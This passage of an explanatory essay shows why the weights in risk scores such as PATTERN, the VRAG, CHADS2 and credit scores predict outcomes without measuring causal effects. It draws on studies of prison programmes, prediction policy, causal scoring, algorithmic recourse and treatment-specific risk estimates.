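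The drug items show why the points are not treatment effects. A man who never had a drug problem gets −9, a better score than the −6 for someone who completes months of residential treatment. Comparing that −6 with the 0 for someone who needs treatment and hasn't completed any comes closer to measuring the effect of treatment, but people who finish treatment may differ from those who don't, as in the invented programme above.

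The law ties early release to a prisoner's PATTERN risk level. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they take part in approved programmes or activities. Those at minimum or low risk can earn 15 days if their risk level has not risen over two assessments. The credits allow a prisoner to move to a halfway house or home confinement, or to start supervised release up to a year early. Only prisoners at minimum or low risk can use the credits, unless a warden approves an exception. The law also excludes people convicted of certain crimes.

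A young man with a long record may therefore attend every available programme, earn months of credit and be unable to use them. This restriction makes sense if the aim is to release the people least likely to reoffend, because his risk may still be high. But it gives the weakest incentive to those who may need treatment most, which is a problem if the aim is to reward effort or to get high-risk people into treatment.

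The law also requires regular checks on the score. Reviews for the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, found that prisoners whose risk level fell between their first and last assessments were generally less likely to reoffend than those whose level stayed the same or rose. This shows that changes in risk level help predict reoffending, but not that the programmes reduced it, since a prisoner's level can also fall because he got older or stayed out of trouble for a year.

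A 2023 analysis by the Council on Criminal Justice, a research organisation, estimated that people released under the Act had a reoffending rate 37% lower than that of similar people released before it. The Act changed several things at once, including who left prison and when, so the lower rate can't be attributed to the programmes alone. Prisoners who earned credits may also have been more motivated than others with the same risk level.

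Randomised trials avoid this problem. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism* (Beaudry, Yu, Perry and Fazel, 2021) combined 29 of them, with 9,443 participants. The treatments reduced the odds of reoffending by 28% on average. Excluding trials with fewer than 50 people in the treatment group shrank the reduction to 13%, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.68 to 1.11, so the treatments may have had no effect. Small trials often exaggerate benefits because researchers are less likely to publish the disappointing ones. Therapeutic communities, in which prisoners live together and help run their own treatment, had better results.

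These trials covered psychological treatment, so they leave open whether job training or schooling works. They do show that a programme's effect has to be measured separately, and that it may be much smaller than the difference in outcomes between people who finished the programme and people who didn't. PATTERN's general count gives each completed programme the same credit, whether it reduces crime or merely attracts people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

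### Studying interventions instead of predictions

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interventions over Predictions* that critics and defenders of risk scores have concentrated on the wrong questions. Both sides mostly debate accuracy and bias, and take for granted that the purpose is to predict crime. Barabas and colleagues want researchers to find out why people offend and what would help them. They would still use machine learning, but only to suggest features for researchers to test with causal methods, ideally experiments.

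One concern is that predicting risk encourages courts to restrict people. If a court knows only that a man is high-risk, detaining him or watching him more closely may seem the only sensible response. If it knew that he kept missing court because he had no transport, it could arrange a lift.

The response to a prediction can also affect later scores and whether the prediction appears correct. The VRAG gives 3 points for failing on an earlier conditional release, which includes breaking the rules of probation. An officer who visits a man every week will notice more broken rules than one who visits every three months. A high score that leads to closer supervision can therefore produce the record that raises the next score, even if the man behaves no worse. Conversely, the American Psychiatric Association points out that when a clinician recognises a high risk and prevents violence, the original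 prediction looks like a false alarm.

Scores can help with the many decisions that involve sorting people by risk, even if every item is a marker rather than a cause of crime. For example, a probation service with too few officers can use a score to decide whom to see most often. In Snowden and colleagues' data, 63.8% of the patients with the highest scores on the simple British scale were convicted of a new offence within two years, compared with 5.4% of those with the lowest.

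Without a score, officials would still make predictions, usually worse ones. Rice and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians' opinions about the risk of violence had no association with VRAG scores, even though the clinicians had seen the scores. Understanding causes doesn't necessarily improve a prediction. According to the American Psychiatric Association, research has not confirmed that thinking about causes predicts rare events better than relying on correlations.

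An experiment in Philadelphia combined the two approaches. In *Low-Intensity Community Supervision for Low-Risk Offenders*, Barnes and colleagues (2010) used a forecasting model to identify 1,559 people on probation or parole who were unlikely to commit a serious crime. They randomly assigned some of these people to officers with very large caseloads, who saw them much less often than usual. After a year, the people seen less often had reoffended at a similar rate to those supervised as usual.

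The model could identify these people without any causal information, but it took random assignment to show that they would do equally well with less supervision. The trial included only low-risk people, so it did not test whether officers would prevent any crime by spending the time they saved on people with high scores.

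## When a predictive weight is enough, and what to do when it is not

The Philadelphia model could pick out people who needed less supervision without explaining why anyone commits crimes. Many useful decisions require only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know how likely rain is, and a falling barometer helps her even though it doesn't cause rain.

### Decisions that need only a forecast

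Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare the umbrella with a rain dance. An official who considers paying for a rain dance during a drought has to know whether the dance brings rain. They put the difference in an equation, in which X is the action, Y is the weather and π is the payoff:

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X)

The first term is what the action is worth if the weather stays as it is. The second is the action's effect on the weather multiplied by the value of that change. An umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so its second term is zero. Its first term depends on whether it rains, so deciding whether to carry one requires only a forecast. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so its value depends on the causal effect ∂Y/∂X.

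When only the forecast matters, a designer can improve predictions by deliberately biasing a weight. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a regression that estimates one weight as 1, give or take 0.001, and another as 4, give or take 10. The second estimate is mostly noise, so shrinking that weight or dropping it may well improve the predictions.

Their main example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little good to someone who dies within a year. They fitted a logistic model with a lasso penalty to the insurance records of 65,395 Medicare patients who had the operation, and tested it on 32,695 others. Between one and twelve months after surgery, 4.2% of all patients died, compared with 24.2% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. The researchers estimate that giving the operations of this high-risk group to eligible patients with a typical risk instead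 would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people who would benefit. The model could draw on 3,305 features, and none of them has to be a cause of death for this reallocation to work.

The researchers still had to think about causes. They left out deaths in the first month, because the surgery itself may have caused some of them. They also checked whether the patients at highest risk had the most to gain, and found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections did not vary much with predicted risk. The researchers trained the model only on people who had had surgery, but the replacement patients had not. If surgeons had turned some of the replacement patients away because of frailty that the records don't show, those patients' true risk would be higher than predicted. Van Geloven and colleagues raise a similar concern about EuroSCORE, which predicts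 death after heart surgery. Its designers used data only from patients who had the surgery, but others suggested using it to decide whether to operate.

Good forecasts can bring large gains. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each was a "free lunch". They take this as a reason for more research and careful evaluation, not necessarily for using these algorithms everywhere.

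### Life insurance and long life

In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1979) quotes a letter she received from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. TIAA's policyholders lived longer on average than people insured by companies that served the general public, but TIAA admitted in the letter that buying a policy would not make her live longer.

A model that predicts how long people live could give a TIAA policy a positive weight, and an insurer could sensibly use that weight to set prices. But the weight is no reason for anyone to buy a policy. Cartwright argues that a strategy is effective only if it raises the chance of reaching the goal among people who are alike in every other cause of it:

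Σ P(G | S, Kⱼ) · P(Kⱼ) > Σ P(G | Kⱼ) · P(Kⱼ)

G is the goal, S is the strategy and each Kⱼ is one combination of the other causes. The formula compares the chance of G with and without S within each combination, then averages the results, weighting each combination by its share of the population. Suppose 60% of college teachers and 40% of other people reach the age of 85, whether or not they have a policy. Policyholders then live longer on average because so many of them are teachers. Cartwright was already a college teacher, so only one combination applied to her, and her chance was 60% with or without a policy.

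The formula works only if the analyst holds the right things fixed. Cartwright's example is the graduate school at Berkeley, which rejected a larger share of women than of men. But most of its 85 departments admitted women at about the same rate as men, and some admitted them at a higher rate. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Comparing men and women within departments is reasonable because applying to a crowded department causes rejection. If the difference had disappeared only when applicants were grouped by roller-skating ability, nobody would have accepted that as a defence. The admission records could look the same in both cases, so the analyst needs knowledge from outside the data to choose the right grouping.

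### Choosing whom to treat with a score that isn't causal

Deciding whom to treat is partly a causal problem and partly a prediction problem. The treatment has to work, but the features in the score don't have to be causes if the score picks the right people.

Fernández-Loría and Loría (2022), in *Causal Scoring*, distinguish three things a score might get right. It might equal the size of the treatment's effect on each person. It might only rank people correctly by how much they would benefit. Or it might only separate those whose benefit would exceed a threshold from those whose benefit wouldn't. A score that ranks people correctly can also separate them at any threshold, provided the user finds the right cutoff on the score.

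One of their examples is a nudge. Suppose a clinic plans to send reminders about a check-up, and a reminder adds 0.5 to each patient's log-odds of coming. The clinic has never sent reminders, so it can predict only who would come without one.

| Chance of coming without a reminder | Chance with a reminder | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 15.5% | 5.5 |
| 30% | 41.4% | 11.4 |
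| 45% | 57.4% | 12.4 |
| 60% | 71.2% | 11.2 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 |

If no patient's predicted chance of attending is above about 44%, a higher prediction always goes with a larger effect from a reminder, so a clinic with 100 reminders should send them to the 100 patients with the highest predictions. But if some patients have a 95% chance, the same rule wastes reminders on people who would have come anyway.

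A score can also rank patients in the wrong order and still be good enough. If the chances run from 0% to 60%, the patients at the top gain slightly less than those at 45%. But everyone above 28% gains more than 11 points and everyone below gains less, so a clinic that wants to reach everyone who would gain at least 11 points can use 28% as its cutoff.

Fernández-Loría and Loría give two conditions that together guarantee the right order. The first, full latent mediation, is that the features carry information about the score and the effect only through one underlying quantity, here how inclined a patient already is to come. The second, latent synchrony, is that the score and the effect rise and fall together as this quantity changes. The patients with a 95% chance break the second condition. The first would fail if the features also predicted how well a reminder works, for example because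 some patients can't read its language. In simulations, the order stayed roughly right when such differences were small, or when the nudge worked better on people already more inclined to act.

The same reasoning applies to clinical scores. Suppose a blood thinner halved the stroke rate at every CHADS2 score. It would prevent about four strokes per 100 patient-years in patients with 4 points and about one in patients with 0 points. The score would therefore rank patients correctly by benefit even if none of its items caused strokes.

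In the invented pneumonia example, patients with asthma died less often in the records because most of them got intensive care. A score fitted to those records would therefore give patients without asthma priority for intensive care, even though intensive care lowered the death rate by 12 percentage points for patients with asthma and by only 7 for the rest.

Fernández-Loría and Loría tested non-causal scores on data from an advertising experiment with almost 14 million people, 85% of whom the company randomly targeted with ads. One model estimated the ad's effect on each person's chance of buying. Another predicted who would buy, and it greatly overstated the ad's effect. Yet it was slightly better at ranking people by how much the ad affected them. Effects are hard to estimate when only 0.3% of people buy anything. Purchases are easier to predict, and the people more likely to buy happened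 to be the ones the ad affected more. Such a low purchase rate also puts nearly everyone near the top of the reminder table, where the order is right. Checking the ranking still required a randomised experiment, which many users of non-causal scores don't have.

### Advice to someone refused a loan

For a lender, credit scoring is a forecasting problem, and Kleinberg and colleagues list it as one. A rejected applicant may instead want to know what led to the refusal and what she should do now, two questions that *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) separates. The second is about "algorithmic recourse", the term researchers use for a set of changes that would get her a better decision.

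Lenders can draw reasons for a refusal directly from a score, for example by telling an applicant that 50 more points on her credit score would have been enough. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) repeats the common criticism that such statements give people a target without explaining how to reach it. They also don't show whether reaching the target would make the applicant more likely to repay.

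Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least 10 points and gives 2 points for having a landline telephone. Of the people with 10 points, 90% repay, compared with 80% of those with 8. An applicant with 8 points installs a landline on the lender's advice and gets her loan, but her chance of repaying is still 80%. If 100 people do the same and join 100 who already had 10 points, 170 of the 200 repay, or 85%. If the lender needs a rate of 88%, it will have to raise its cutoff or change its points. The people who installed a landline will then be refused again, perhaps along with people who always had one.

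Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. They derive a formula for the changes that a person will make when a lender uses a linear score and tells her how to raise it. If changing one feature doesn't affect the others, the formula reduces to

change in a feature = κ × weight / (2 × cost)

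Here κ measures how strongly people respond, and the cost term measures how hard the feature is to change. If two features have the same weight and one is four times as hard to change, people will change the easier one four times as much. The feature's effect on repayment doesn't appear in the formula, so people get the same advice whether or not it helps them repay.

Their remedy is to refit the score while allowing for how people will respond to it, and to repeat this until the weights stop changing. They tested it on partly simulated loan applications and on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Its advantage over an ordinary score grew as people responded more strongly. But the researchers simulated the responses, and the method requires a causal diagram that a real lender may not have.

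König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, compare three kinds of advice:

- A counterfactual explanation gives the easiest change to the features that would reverse the decision.
- Causal recourse also allows for the effects of one feature on another, but still aims only at the decision.
- Improvement-focused recourse recommends the easiest action that would probably make the applicant qualified.

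They illustrate the difference with a company that screens software engineers and has found that good candidates often have a master's degree or an active account on GitHub, where programmers publish code. Studying for the degree makes someone a better engineer. An active account is an effect of being a good engineer, and free tools can fake the activity.

In one test, König and colleagues used college admission data to predict students' first-year grades. After applicants followed the advice, the researchers refitted the model on data that included them. The share of these applicants whom the model accepted fell by nearly 80 percentage points for the first two kinds of advice and did not change for the third. The fall was so large partly because the test made features that were only effects of ability the easiest to change.

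Even advice to change a real cause can fail. In another of their examples, 45% of applicants without a degree are qualified, compared with 55% of those with one. Among applicants without a degree, the qualified ones are active on GitHub and the others aren't, so the company rejects only the unqualified ones. If all the rejected applicants get a degree, the degree makes only 18% of them qualified. They now have the same profile as graduates the company used to accept, but a smaller share of them is qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, only about 43% of people with that profile are qualified, so a company that wants at least an even chance rejects everyone with it.

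A counterfactual explanation is enough for an applicant who only wants to know how to get the loan, at least until the lender changes its score. But if she gets the loan and then defaults, both she and the lender will be worse off. König and colleagues advise giving only recommendations that can improve the applicant's qualification. This seems right for advice, though it shouldn't stop a lender from explaining its decision. The lender can report which features lowered her score and recommend a change only when it has evidence that the change helps people repay. Anyone who rewards completed programmes with a better score, as PATTERN does, needs the same kind of evidence.

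### Changing the score sheet or the weights

A written warning helped some readers in the salary experiment described earlier, but it leaves the numbers as they are. Designers can also change what the sheet shows or how they calculate the points.

One option is to print each feature's frequency in every class beside its points. If the infection score built on blood donors showed that only 5% of its comparison group cough, a doctor would notice that far more of her own uninfected patients do. The frequencies would also expose a suppressor, which would have points despite being equally common in both classes. For measurements such as brain recordings, converting the weights into a pattern serves the same purpose. But frequencies can't reveal confounding, because a confounded feature such as yellow fingers really is more common among people with lung cancer.

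Another option is to force the signs of the weights to match what experts believe. Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification*, built this into SLIM, a method for fitting scoring systems that classify cases instead of estimating risks. They compare a model with implausible signs to the sentence "rhinoceroses can fly", which is easy to understand but not believable. With SLIM, a designer who thinks that fighting makes couples less happy can require a negative weight on how often they fight.

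Forbidding negative weights often reduces accuracy only slightly. In the earlier example of prior arrests and convictions, it would drop convictions, which added almost nothing to the predictions. The constraint can also make a score safer, as it would have for asthma in the pneumonia model.

But sign constraints only make the weights look more plausible. A barometer's weight already has the expected sign, so a constraint would not change it. Even when the sign is right, the size of the weight may be unrelated to the size of the effect. A doctor who sees that every sign agrees with her training may take this as evidence that the points measure causes, even though the designer imposed the agreement. A score sheet should therefore state which signs the designer fixed in advance.

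Someone who wants to estimate each feature's effect can fit a separate model for each one, as in the study of California births. This avoids the Table 2 fallacy but not unmeasured confounding, and the separate estimates don't add up to a risk score. If a hospital needs both a forecast and effect estimates, it should keep the original points for the forecast and publish the effects in a separate table.

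### Predicting the risk under a stated treatment

To decide on a treatment, a doctor may need only the patient's risk with and without it, not the effect of every feature. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that one of these risks can be enough. If the risk without treatment is very low, the patient can skip treatment however well it works. If the outlook is poor even with treatment, the doctor may decide against it.

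Designers can estimate these risks from ordinary records if they have data on the confounders. Suppose half the patients with some illness have a severe form, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases but only 20% of the mild ones:

| | Death rate if treated | Death rate if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 2% | 4% |
| Severe cases | 10% | 20% |
| All patients, as recorded | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| All patients, if doctors treated everyone or no one | 6% | 12% |

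The treatment halves the death rate in both groups. In the records it seems harmful, because most of the treated patients were severe cases. The last row averages the mild and severe rates using each group's share of all patients, which is half. This is Cartwright's formula again, with severity as the other cause.

Severity doesn't have to appear in the finished score. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend choosing the predictors separately from the confounders. If severity came from a specialist's assessment that a family doctor doesn't have, the designer can use it in the calculation and then publish a score that uses only facts the family doctor knows. The score would give two risks for each patient, one with treatment and one without.

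The calculation assumes that the designer has measured every important confounder. In a randomised trial, treated and untreated patients are alike on average, so an ordinary predictive model can estimate both risks. But trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient, and some participants stop taking the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues mention combining trials with ordinary records to cover more people.

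They also recommend starting follow-up when the doctor makes the decision, and including only patients for whom every option was possible. The data should separate patients who are starting a drug from those who already take it. In PREDICT, the New Zealand model described earlier, a single box for blood pressure medicine covers both groups. Measuring the features before treatment starts excludes mediators, such as a blood pressure that the drug has already lowered.

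Current reporting guidance could make these choices easier to see. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, covers what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model, and PROBAST+AI, from 2025, helps readers judge a model's quality, risk of bias and applicability. Van Geloven and colleagues propose adding a "prediction estimand" to both, meaning an exact description of the risk a model predicts, including the patients, outcome, period and treatment that the prediction assumes. In 2022, other researchers published a plan for a separate guideline on causal prediction models.

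Van Geloven and colleagues want the description to reach the people who use the model as well as those who read the research paper. It would fit on a score sheet. The CHADS2 table could be headed "strokes per 100 patient-years in people not taking warfarin", and the pneumonia model could be labelled "risk of death for patients treated in hospital". A doctor considering sending a patient home could then see that the pneumonia figure doesn't apply to patients treated at home.
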